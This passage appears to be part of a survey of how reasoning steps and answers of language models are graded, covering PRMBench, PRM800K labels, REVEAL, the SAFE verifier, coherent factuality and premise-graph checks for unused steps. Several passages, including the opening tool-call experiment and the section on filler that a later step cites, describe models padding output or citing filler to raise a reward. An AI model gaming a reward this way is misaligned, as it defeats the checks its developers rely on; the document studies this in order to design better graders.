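In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the excess more directly in a chemistry experiment. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions by calling software tools, such as a compound database or a molar mass calculator. Each question came with a reference list of calls, 3.15 on average. One reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right inputs.

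The model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It called 98 percent of the tools on the reference lists, though not always with the right inputs, and in 97 percent of its attempts it used up its budget without giving an answer. With each of three rewards that included precision, it averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and always stopped before the budget ran out. One of these rewards depended only on which tools the model used, so it did not penalize repeated calls, yet fewer than 1 percent of calls were repeats.

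Tool calls are only analogous to claims, because a call is an action and is neither true nor false. The experiment shows that a model may do far too much when a reward counts only what the model covers, and that a precision term can stop this. It doesn't show how well a grader can recognize unnecessary sentences, because a program could check each call against a reference list.

### The cost of deciding what is necessary

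FORK treats a true and helpful remark that the rubric's author didn't foresee the same as filler, because its grader is instructed that a unit with no credit is "never necessary". There is some evidence that this loses useful content. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark whose rubrics weren't used in training, the model trained with the coverage reward scored 64.4 percent and the one trained with FORK scored 58.9, though both were well above the untrained model's 48.3. On HealthBench, FORK lost less than one point.

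Training with FORK seems to have kept the warnings in medical answers. The answers' safety rating was 5.46 out of 7 before training, 4.98 with the coverage reward and 6.06 with FORK. But RubricHub's medical rubrics often include items for advice such as seeing a doctor, so these ratings are little evidence that FORK also keeps useful context that no item covers.

Rubrics can also be wrong about what an answer needs. Common defects include penalizing reasonable caveats and insisting on one method among several, according to *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026). *RubricCraft* (2026) reports an audit of 19 rubrics that its method had repaired after different models' solutions disagreed with them. In 11 cases, the reference solution was wrong. Dariani and colleagues dropped 57 of their 1,623 training questions because some tools now return different results,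 so a model could have lost reward for making the right call.

Some methods for grading mathematics allow for unexpected solutions. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) tells the grader to match the steps of a different but valid proof to rubric items with the same logical role. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) grades each solution with both a fixed and a flexible rubric and keeps the higher score. Both approaches rely more on the grader's judgment. Keeping the higher score could also be risky in training, because a model could raise its reward by exploiting either rubric.

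*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward called CuRe to train a model to describe videos. CuRe's precision score gives full credit to a claim that is true of the video and appears in a reference caption and, as a compromise, half credit to one that is true but absent from the reference. Its recall score also gives some credit for additional true details, but only up to a limit, because otherwise the model could raise its score by adding correct but redundant details. Compared with rewarding ordinary precision and recall, CuRe raised precision on one benchmark from 42.0 to 48.2 percent and left recall almost unchanged.

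Half credit allows for useful details that the reference missed, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pad. Adding a claim worth 0.5 lowers a caption's average precision if it is above 0.5 and raises it if it is below, so the weakest captions still gain from extra details. CuRe therefore needs a separate length penalty to discourage padding.

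## Can step-by-step judges recognise a redundant step?

A penalty for unnecessary material works only if the judge can tell which material is unnecessary. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 25 models solutions to mathematics problems, some with redundant steps, and recording which steps each model rejected. On average, the process reward models flagged fewer than one in five of the redundant steps, partly because developers had trained them to judge something else.

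### How PRMBench plants redundant steps

PRMBench contains 6,216 problems with 83,456 labeled steps. Song and colleagues started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels, and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain one of eight kinds of flaw. A ninth category consists of correct alternative solutions.

GPT-4o created redundancy by turning a correct sequence A → B into A → C → B, where C could be removed without affecting the solution. An example would be inserting "12 is even" between Ana's multiplication and her subtraction. Circular logic is a separate category, in which the solution returns to an earlier step before moving on (A → C → A → B). For example, Ana might divide 12 by 3 to get back to 4, then multiply again.

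The redundancy category has 758 problems. Their solutions average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are redundant. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the whole benchmark and judged more than 92 percent of GPT-4o's changes to be correct and reasonable, so a small share of the labels is probably wrong.

### What a score of 50 means

The benchmark's score combines two F1 scores. The first measures how well a judge flags bad steps: it is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are bad and the share of bad steps that the judge flags. The second measures in the same way how well it accepts good steps. The formula is

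score = w₁ × F1(bad steps) + w₂ × F1(good steps),

and the published results match equal weights of one half.

A judge that accepts every step never flags a bad one, so its first F1 score is 0. On the redundancy problems, 13.3 of every 15.3 steps it accepts are good, or 86.9 percent, and it accepts all the good steps. Its second F1 score is therefore

2 × 0.869 × 1 / (0.869 + 1) = 0.930,

and its overall score is 46.5 out of 100. A judge that flagged 13 percent of the steps at random, which is the true share of redundant steps, would score 50. A score near 50 is therefore no evidence that a judge can recognize redundancy at all.

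### The 2025 results

The 14 process reward models averaged 50.5 on redundancy, compared with 80.2 for humans. They averaged 61.5 on factual errors within solutions. The table includes some of these models and two general language models.

| Judge | Redundancy score | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps accepted | Factual-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.2 | – | – | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5 | 47.1% | 90.9% | 72.9 |
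| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 25.1% | 94.0% | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 70.4% | 66.5% | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 5.4% | 97.4% | 73.7 |
| PURE's reward model | 49.2 | 5.2% | 95.2% | 71.1 |
| Accepts every step | 46.5 | 0% | 100% | 44.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 44.0 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 49.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest overall score of any process reward model, and it flagged about half of the erroneous steps in the factual-error category. But in 100 typical redundancy problems, with 200 redundant steps and 1,330 others, it would flag only about 11 of the redundant steps and 35 of the others. The reward model from PURE, the training method based on each solution's weakest step, did no better. Math-Shepherd flagged many redundant steps, but it flagged other steps just as often (44.4 percent), so its judgments didn't distinguish redundant steps from the rest.

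The general models did better, but GPT-4o did so only by also rejecting a third of the useful steps. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores only show what judges could do then.

The human score of 80.2 comes from only one person's judgments of 50 solutions, because three volunteers divided up the nine categories and labeled 50 solutions in each. It still shows that a person can find most of the planted steps.

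The contrast with factual errors also doesn't cleanly separate useless steps from false ones, because a judge has to reject some true but irrelevant steps to do well on factual errors. In one published example from the factual-error category, a solution has to multiply two squared sines. GPT-4o sent it on a detour through the formula for adding sines, which is true, and the next two steps apply that formula correctly. The first false calculation comes after these steps, but the benchmark labels the whole detour as an error.

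### How PRM800K's labelers treated steps that make no progress

PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, had a label for correct steps that achieve nothing. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe how OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no model solution, and gave each step one of three ratings:

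- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and its calculations are easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress toward the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

OpenAI's documentation for the dataset includes an example solution that begins by restating the aim of the problem, which is to find the greatest common factor of two numbers. The labeler rated this step 0, or neutral, because it is not incorrect but makes no progress.

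The written instructions for labelers were more detailed. Labelers were to give the middle rating to repeated facts, encouragement such as "Good job!" and steps that stall. For example, if the problem is to find the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000, working out the first few powers is useful, but a solution that keeps listing them without noticing the pattern should eventually stop getting the top rating. Labelers were to give the lowest rating to off-topic text and reasoning that goes in circles. "12 is even" would probably have received the middle rating, although a strict labeler might have called it off-topic.

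Redundant steps had already caused trouble during labeling. In the first phase, labelers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Lightman and colleagues report that this often led to endless runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but "made frustratingly slow progress". In the second phase, which produced about 95 percent of the labels, labelers rated finished solutions from a model and stopped at the first negative step.

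### How the neutral label dropped out of the score

Lightman and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability that each step was positive, neutral or negative, so it had to learn something about the difference between steps that make progress and steps that don't. To turn those probabilities into a score, they tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative, and combining the step scores by product and by minimum. The best combination was the product with neutral steps counted as positive, which removed that difference from the score.

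Suppose the reward model gives "12 is even" a 10 percent chance of being positive, 85 percent of being neutral and 5 percent of being negative. (These numbers are invented.) The same prediction then gives this redundant step a score of 0.95 if neutral counts as positive, but 0.10 if neutral counts as negative.

Their choice made sense for their purpose, which was to pick a solution with the right final answer from many candidates. A redundant step is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. They did not train a model to produce high-scoring solutions, so no model was rewarded for filling its solutions with neutral steps.

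Song and colleagues observe that steps labeled neutral are often redundant, and suggest training reward models on fewer of them. That might help if the training procedure treats neutral steps as good, because the model would see fewer redundant steps counted as good. But it would also give the model fewer examples of redundancy. Keeping "neutral" as a separate output, and deciding afterward how to score neutral steps, would preserve the information the labelers supplied.

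### Is a correctness model wrong to accept a correct step?

One could object that PRMBench tests process reward models on a task they weren't trained for. If a model has learned to estimate whether a step is correct, it should give "12 is even" a high score. Song and colleagues write that redundant steps "do not affect correctness", yet their benchmark counts it as a mistake when a model accepts one.

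This objection is right about the low scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 5.4 percent mostly reflects what its step scores measure. A typical process reward model outputs one number per step, which cannot show that a step is both true and useless.

Accepting redundant steps also does little harm when the reward model only chooses among finished solutions. Song and colleagues had several reward models choose the best of eight solutions to each problem on two mathematics benchmarks. Math-Shepherd's choices were correct 74.3 percent of the time on average and those of Qwen's smaller reward model 73.4 percent, although Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 overall on PRMBench and the Qwen model scored 65.5. A developer who tested reward models only in this way would have little reason to notice that they accept redundant steps.

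The objection is weaker when developers use the scores to train a model, because each redundant step that the reward model accepts can then add to the reward. Even if the reward model measures correctness accurately, the developer wanted good solutions. A better correctness model would not fix this mismatch, because it comes from how the developer uses the score.

The general language models provide a fairer test of whether a judge can recognize redundancy when asked. PRMBench's evaluation requires a redundancy score as well as a validity score for each step, and a general model can follow that instruction. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best of them, still missed more than half of the redundant steps. Some of its errors may reflect the benchmark's labels, because the original solutions also contain filler. In the example about sines, "Ok, now we just need to compute the sines" counts as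 a good step, although a PRM800K labeler could reasonably have rated it neutral.

### REVEAL and the rarity of irrelevant steps

Other judges assess relevance separately, which avoids having one score stand for both truth and usefulness. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a dataset called REVEAL to test such judges on questions that take several steps to answer. Its main part contains 1,002 answers from three language models, with 3,360 steps. Five annotators worked on each answer and decided:

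1. whether the step is relevant to answering the question
2. whether it states a fact about the world, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both
3. for a fact, whether paragraphs from Wikipedia support it
4. for an inference, whether it follows from the earlier steps

Separating these labels shows exactly what is wrong with a step. In one example, an answer states the populations of Texas and California and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, so that step fails on factual support. The conclusion still passes on logic because it follows from the two figures. Jacovi and colleagues do not count irrelevance against an answer, since they hold that an irrelevant step does not make the reasoning incorrect.

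Jacovi and colleagues tested language models including GPT-3 and PaLM 2 on each kind of label. The best judge of whether a paragraph supported a step was a smaller model trained to detect entailment, with an average F1 score of 88.4. The best score on logic was 77.6. On relevance, every model gave the most common answer, "relevant", and the F1 score was close to zero, so they left the relevance results out of their main comparison.

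Accuracy alone would not have shown this failure, because annotators marked 98.6 percent of the steps as relevant. A judge that always answers "relevant" would be right 98.6 percent of the time and catch no irrelevant steps. Only about 47 of the 3,360 steps were irrelevant, too few to measure precisely how well a judge finds them.

The low number also reflects the kind of answers in REVEAL. They average 3.4 steps and come from models that were following short, simple examples and had not been rewarded for each correct step. REVEAL is good evidence that irrelevant steps were rare in such answers, but it provides little evidence about the answers of a model that has learned to pad.

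People also disagreed about relevance. Jacovi and colleagues set aside answers containing a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed about factual support or logic. They examined the causes of disagreement in 52 inference steps and found problems with calculations or units in 42 percent and a dispute about relevance in 23 percent. So relevance can complicate a judgment about logic even when annotators record the two separately.

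### The 2026 SAFE verifier

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) introduces a verifier that checks usefulness before truth. It works on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. This SAFE is unrelated to the older factuality metric of the same name, which checks claims against web search results.

The verifier reads each step as soon as a model writes it, along with the question, the passages and the earlier steps. If it finds a problem, it names the type of error, explains it and tells the model what to do next. The model then revises the step before continuing. The verifier looks first for what Kwon and colleagues call procedural errors:

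| Error | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overthinking | Continues to gather facts after reaching the answer |
| Inefficiency | Writes a step that neither states a fact nor draws an inference |
| Off-topic | Follows facts that do not connect to the answer |
| Redundancy | Repeats something it has already established |

A redundant step in the wider sense, one that the argument doesn't need, could fall under any of these four. The verifier makes this check before it assesses whether the passages support the step and whether its logic is sound.

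In one example, the question is whether the directors of two films, *The Raft of the Dead* and *The World Gone Mad*, come from the same country. The first four steps correctly identify the directors as Carl Boese, from Germany, and Christy Cabanne, from America. The fifth step repeats that Boese is from Germany. This is true and the passages support it, so a fact-checker would pass it. The correct verdict for this step in SAFE's training data is "redundancy", with an instruction to compare the two countries.

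Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, on about 11,500 examples like this one. A larger model had created most of the faulty steps by inserting errors into sound reasoning. They paired the verifier with five other models on 3,000 questions. Average accuracy was 76.7 percent without checking, 85.6 percent with the verifier, and 75.2 percent when the models checked their own steps.

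These figures measure final answers, not how many irrelevant steps the verifier caught or how many useful ones it rejected, so SAFE has no equivalent of the 47.1 percent for Gemini on PRMBench. The closest evidence comes from training the verifier without the procedural category, which lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points, depending on the model that wrote the answers. Removing the category for unsupported facts lowered it by a similar 1.8 to 2.6 points. Checking for usefulness therefore seems to help a model reach the right answer, perhaps because irrelevant steps use up some of the ten it is allowed or lead it away from the question.

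Procedural errors made up 64.1 percent of the errors the verifier reported. Kwon and colleagues conclude that many failures come from badly structured reasoning, not from missing facts. But the order of the checks probably inflates the procedural share. Each faulty step gets only one label, and the check for procedural errors comes first, so a step that is both off-topic and false counts as procedural.

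### How far judges agree on usefulness

Measuring a judge's accuracy on useless steps requires reliable labels, and some evidence suggests these are hard to get. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that search for documents before answering. An open model, QwQ-32B, labelled the steps, and a stronger model audited a sample of the labels. Their chance-corrected agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for steps that ran a search.

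For reasoning steps, the label depended on whether the step provided "new useful information", and agreement was only 0.12. *PRO-Step* attributes this to the question being subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is imprecise. In a separate check of 50 sample runs, people agreed with 84 percent of QwQ-32B's labels, but that figure covers all types of step, and agreement on reasoning steps alone could be much lower.

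## Checking what each step follows from and what uses it

Judges often disagree about whether a reasoning step is useful, as the audit in *PRO-Step* illustrates. An evaluator can ask the narrower question of which earlier statements each step relies on. The answers form a premise graph, which links each step to its premises. A program can follow the links forward to check that each step has support, or back from the answer to find the steps that contribute to it. Most methods that build such graphs check only for support.

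### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, use a premise graph to delete doubtful claims from a solution without leaving gaps in the argument. An earlier filter, by Mohri and Hashimoto, judged each claim alone. In one problem, the task is to find two missing coordinates of points on a straight line. The solution calculates the line's slope in two ways and sets the results equal. The earlier filter deleted one of the slopes but kept the sentence that compares them. Every remaining claim was true, but the comparison no longer had a basis in the text.

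Coherent factuality rules this out. A solution is an ordered list of distinct claims, y₁ to yₙ, and it is coherently factual if, for every i,

yᵢ is deducible from (y₁, ..., yᵢ₋₁), X and C.

X is the question and C is the ground truth, meaning the statements that a solution may assume without proof. The ground truth depends on the problem. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the problem is to prove it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. In their tests, human annotators decided which steps were deducible.

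Under the definition, whether a claim is acceptable depends only on what comes before it. Any opening stretch of a coherently factual solution is therefore also coherently factual, so a solution can stop before reaching an answer and still pass.

### Filtering with a statistical guarantee

The filter works in five stages:

1. GPT-4 splits the solution into claims.
2. GPT-4o lists the earlier claims that each claim depends on, which gives the premise graph.
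3. GPT-4 writes five other solutions to the same problem. A claim that rarely appears in them gets a high risk score.
4. For each possible risk limit, a program removes the claims above the limit, and then every claim that has lost a direct or indirect premise.
5. The program chooses a limit by using calibration problems, for which people have labeled the solutions.

In the last stage, the program finds the risk level at which each calibration solution first lets in an error or a gap. It then sets a limit that keeps all but a chosen share, α, of these solutions free of both. If the calibration problems and a new problem come from the same source, the result is

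1 − α ≤ P(the filtered solution is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration problems. With α = 0.1 and 99 such problems, the probability is between 90 and 91 percent. The lower bound holds even if the premise graphs are poor. The upper bound also requires adequate graphs and an error in every unfiltered solution.

This probability is an average over problems, so it doesn't apply to any particular solution. The guarantee also holds only if new solutions resemble the calibration solutions. If a developer trained a model to pass the filter, the model's solutions could change and the guarantee would no longer apply.

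A filter could meet its target by deleting nearly everything, so the share of claims it keeps also matters. On competition problems from MATH, the coherent filter kept close to 80 percent of the claims while reaching 90 percent coherent factuality, and nearly 90 percent of the claims while reaching 85 percent coherent factuality. The earlier filter missed its targets when annotators judged its output for coherence.

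Coherent solutions also helped GPT more on a second attempt. Its error rate on the original problems was 28 percent. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it coherently filtered solutions to complete, with α = 0.05, the rate fell to 10 percent, compared with 26 percent for solutions from the earlier filter.

The results on FELM, a set of word problems that require reasoning, were similar but less certain. The annotators labeled single claims instead of whole filtered solutions, so the evaluation assumed the graphs were right, and the filter narrowly missed some of its targets. A simple graph that links each claim to the next worked better than on MATH, which suggests that the reasoning in FELM is more linear.

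Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to draw graphs for FActScore's biographies. The graphs made no sense and contained loops, because facts about a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. The method therefore suits arguments but is of little use for long answers that list facts.

### A non sequitur can pass

Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not require relevance to the question and would count "logically consistent non-sequiturs" as correct. They consider a relevance requirement unnecessary because the models they studied consistently tried to give a relevant response. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to physics and other sciences and repeats both the admission and the justification almost word for word.

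Song and colleagues gave much the same reason for leaving relevance out of VeriScore. It has the same weakness here, because a model trained on coherent factuality could learn to add any number of sound deductions that don't help answer the question. Even without such training, solutions could be coherent without answering the question. With α = 0.1, 36 percent of the error-free filtered solutions did not contain a correct final answer.

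The filter may remove some irrelevant claims by accident. Other solutions to the pen problem would rarely mention that 12 is even, so that remark would probably get a high risk score. But a sentence that restates the question would get a low score, because many other solutions would include it too.

What coherent factuality performs is a forward check, which asks whether each step follows from earlier steps, the question and accepted background. To find a sound step that leads nowhere, an evaluator needs a backward check:

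1. Mark the final answer.
2. Mark every premise of each marked step.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
4. Report the unmarked steps as unused.

Ana's solution to the pen problem passes the forward check in full. Only the backward check finds the redundant step.

| Step | Premises | Forward check | Backward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | The number of pens and their price | Passes | Marks it as a premise of the subtraction |
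| 12 is even | 4 × 3 = 12 | Passes | Leaves it unmarked |
| 20 − 12 = 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 and the 20-dollar note | Passes | Starts here |

The backward check doesn't test whether a step is true. It would mark the same two steps if Ana had written "20 − 12 = 9", so an evaluator needs both checks. Both examine only the written argument and don't show which steps the model used to reach its answer.

### How verifiers find the premises

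A model can produce a premise graph while solving the problem. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 number the facts in a question and cite the smallest set of facts and earlier steps that each new step used, as in "#4 (by #2)". The same model then verified each step given only the cited premises.

They tested this on six kinds of problem, with equal numbers of valid and flawed solutions, so guessing would score 50 percent. When GPT-3.5 judged whole solutions at once, it was right 52 percent of the time, because it approved almost everything. Checking each step separately against only the premises it cited raised this to 69 percent. Checking each step against every earlier statement gave 57 percent, so removing irrelevant material accounts for much of the improvement.

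The method depends on correct citations. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the statement about the difference, so the verifier rejected the step for missing the March figure. Ling and colleagues regard this as a real flaw in the reasoning, but the error was in the citation, and discarding such solutions slightly lowered the accuracy of final answers.

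Another approach adds the links afterwards. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but no longer enough if any of them is removed. They compared two ways of finding premises. A model can read the solution so far and list all of a step's premises at once, or it can judge every pair of steps separately, which takes 105 judgments for a 15-step solution.

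Two figures measure the quality of the links. Precision is the share of proposed premises that are correct, and recall is the share of correct premises that the model found. These are results for the all-at-once method on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH:

| Model | Problems | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K | 81.3% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 69.8% | 96.8% |
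| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 69.4% | 89.8% |

The pairwise method found more premises in some tests, but it also returned more wrong ones. On correct GSM8K solutions, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7 to 99.0 percent and lowered its precision from 89.4 to 75.3 percent. Models often counted a premise of a premise as a direct premise. These scores were computed against reference links from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with four, usually because o1-preview had listed an unnecessary premise.

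Verifying steps against their premises helped, as in the 2023 study. GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps as correct or wrong rose from 68.5 to 79.8 percent on GSM8K. The largest gain was on steps that are sound in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake. In solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognized 13.2 percent of these steps when it read the whole solution and 44.9 percent when it worked with premises.

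*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2025) uses a logic solver for the forward check. A logic solver is a program that can prove whether one formula follows from others. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver checks whether the formula follows from what the argument has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from a birth year of 2005 until the model adds a rule connecting age with birth year.

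Most solutions fail this strict test, though the ones that pass are more likely to have correct answers:

| Problems | Solutions that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Without the added premises, only 3.3 percent of the ProofWriter solutions passed, so written reasoning evidently leaves a lot unstated. Feng and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each added commonsense premise was necessary for its step, and it found 77 to 81 percent of them necessary. This check catches premises that a step doesn't need, but it doesn't test whether anything later uses the step itself.

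### Why entailment ignores relevance

VeriCoT's solver uses classical logic, in which a statement that cannot be false follows from any premises, so it would approve "12 is even" immediately.

The solver would accept "20 − 12 = 8" just as quickly without the multiplication. A premise graph based on what the solver required would then not link the two calculations, so a backward check would report the multiplication as unused. To prevent this, the translation has to treat the subtraction as a statement about Ana's change, which depends on what the pens cost.

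In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when others are added. Rubin-Toles and colleagues similarly assume that a deducible claim remains deducible when further sound claims come before it. Under this assumption, surplus links are harmless in the forward check, but an irrelevant statement among a step's premises can also go unnoticed.

Relevance logic drops this principle and requires a proof to use its premises. In *Entailment*, Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap (1975) number the assumptions in a proof and label each line with the numbers of the assumptions used to derive it. Suppose assumption 1 describes Ana's purchase, assumption 2 gives her payment and assumption 3 states that pens contain ink. The conclusion that her change is 8 dollars is labeled 1 and 2. Because 3 is absent, the rules do not permit the inference "if pens contain ink, Ana's change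 is 8 dollars". Classical logic permits it once the change is known.

With relevance logic, we would still need a backward check, because the logic's rule applies to assumptions, not to every line of a proof. The remark that Ana's total is even would carry the number 1 and could stay in a valid proof although no later line uses it.

### Following the links back from the answer

Some methods look for unused steps. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) had models write each step of a solution with a justification, a list of the earlier steps it relies on and a conclusion. A solution passes their logical closeness test if every step except the final answer is cited by at least one later step. Since citations only point to earlier steps, every step in a solution that passes leads to the final answer.

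Many correct solutions contained unused steps. On AIME 2025, a demanding American school competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.4 percent of problems correctly, but only 17.0 percent of its attempts were both correct and free of unused steps. When the model could think at length before writing its solution, the figures rose to 64.0 and 35.9 percent.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models search among possibilities instead of following a line of inference, but missing citations could explain part of it. Gemini's correct solutions averaged about 30 steps, and one uncited step fails a solution. If each useful step had just a 3 percent chance of being left uncited by mistake, only about 40 percent of solutions with 30 useful steps would pass (0.97³⁰). Zhang and colleagues obtained similar scores when other models identified the links, so the gap is less likely to come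 from how one particular model identifies them. Their score also leaves out the forward check, so a solution can count as "perfect reasoning" even if an intermediate step is wrong, as long as its answer is correct.

For each step in a solution, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to derive it. They call a step off-path if it doesn't lead to the answer. In solutions to MATH problems by Qwen3-30B, off-path steps made up about 23 percent of the text. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning lowered the share to 13 percent, and telling it to elaborate on its off-path steps raised it to 39 percent. The check therefore detects deliberate padding, at least when the instructions name the kind of step the check looks for.

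Liu and colleagues also deleted the off-path steps and had each model answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. This is consistent with the deleted steps being redundant, but it is not strong evidence, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer without steps that the written argument needs.

Deleting off-path steps can also improve training data. Liu and colleagues removed them from a smaller Qwen model's correct solutions and trained the model to imitate the shortened versions. On MATH, its solutions then averaged 46 off-path tokens (word fragments), compared with 67 after training on unedited solutions. Accuracy was 78.2 percent in both cases. Because this method does not reward the model for passing the check, it does not directly encourage disguised padding.

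A person can also trace how the steps connect. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a program that displays a model's reasoning as a diagram, with links from the all-at-once method. One participant used it on a question about which New York Yankee had the most walks in 1977. He found that the answer rested on very few steps and that a section listing candidate players did not lead to it. The model had gathered facts about one candidate, Roy White, and then dropped him without making the comparison, so the unused steps revealed a gap in the argument rather than padding.

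| Method | Source of the links | Forward check | Backward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent factuality | GPT-4o draws the graph | Yes | No, but the graph would allow one |
| Deductive verification | The model cites premises as it writes | Yes | No, but the citations would allow one |
| Premise-augmented chains | A model lists premises afterwards | Yes | No, but the links would allow one |
| VeriCoT | The solver considers all earlier steps together | Yes | No, and it would first need to record which steps each proof used |
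| ReasonDiag | A model lists premises afterwards | Yes | Yes, by the user |
| DAG-Math | The model cites premises as it writes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Minimal sets of sufficient premises | No | Yes |

Two of the forward methods already trace links between steps for other purposes. Mukherjee and colleagues use them to find steps that inherit an error. Rubin-Toles and colleagues adjust a claim's risk score using the scores of the claims that depend on it, but they don't penalize a claim when no other claim depends on it.

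### Surplus and missing links

A backward check needs a more accurate graph than a forward check. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that recall matters most because an extra premise doesn't prevent a verifier from confirming a step. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also prefer extra links to missing ones. They are right about the forward check, but a single extra link can hide a redundant step from the backward check. If a model lists "12 is even" as a premise of "20 − 12 = 8", perhaps because both mention 12, the backward check will mark all three of Ana's steps as used.

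Such links are common. The better models achieved a precision of about 70 percent on MATH, so about three in ten of the premises they proposed were wrong. The simple graph that links each claim to the next is an extreme case. Every step in it leads to the last one, so a backward check could never find an unused step.

Missing links cause the opposite mistake, making a useful step appear unused, along with any earlier steps that matter only through it. Suppose a solution is a single chain of ten steps and a model independently finds each of the nine links 95 percent of the time. It will find all nine only about 63 percent of the time. Otherwise, the backward check will report at least one necessary step as unused.

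Graph quality also varies a lot between models. For ten MATH solutions, GPT-4o's graphs needed an average of 1.8 changes to match human-drawn graphs, and all ten were good enough for coherent factuality. Llama 3.1 70B's graphs needed an average of 10.7 changes, and only four of the ten were good enough.

### Filler that a later step cites

An accurate record of citations can still mislead if the writer deliberately cites filler. Suppose Ana's last line read "Since 12 is even and 20 − 12 = 8, the change is 8 dollars." The line cites the remark that 12 is even, so the backward check marks the remark as used. The forward check also passes the line, because the conclusion still follows.

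An evaluator can catch this by removing each cited premise one at a time and checking whether the step still follows. Mukherjee and colleagues' definition requires this in principle, but in practice they rely on a model to list the right premises. Methods that accept the writer's own citations are more vulnerable, because a model rewarded for having no unused steps could learn to cite everything it had written.

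Anderson and Belnap had to close a similar loophole. One can infer "A and B" from A and B, then infer A again from "A and B", so B would appear to have helped prove A. Their rules prevent this by allowing a proof to join two statements only if both rest on the same assumptions.

Removing premises does not catch every detour. Ana could write that 12 is even, so half of it is a whole number, 6, and then subtract 6 twice. This argument uses the evenness of 12, although a shorter one would not. The backward check does not flag that step, because it finds only steps that the given argument doesn't use.

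### Two derivations of one answer

Suppose Ana's solution reaches 8 dollars by multiplying and subtracting, and then again by subtracting 3 dollars four times. Either derivation is enough. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that an ordinary graph has no unique way to represent a claim that follows from either of two others. If the graph links the answer to only one derivation, the choice of which one is arbitrary, and the backward check marks the other as unused. If the graph links the answer to both, the check marks both as used, although Ana could delete either one.

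When a solution derives its answer in two separate ways, removing one step at a time doesn't show which steps matter. The answer survives the loss of any single step, so every step looks redundant, yet deleting them all would destroy the argument. A hypergraph can represent the two derivations as alternatives, because one link can connect a whole set of premises to a conclusion. Liu and colleagues use hypergraphs but choose only one sufficient set of premises for each step, so their method would still count a second derivation as off-path.

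Whether a second derivation is padding depends on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues count a geometry solution that mixes two approaches as imperfect because the model may have reached the right answer by chance. But agreement between two independent methods can also be good evidence that an answer is right.

### Steps that verify a result

If Ana verifies her subtraction with "8 + 12 = 20", the backward check marks that line as unused, just as it marks "12 is even".

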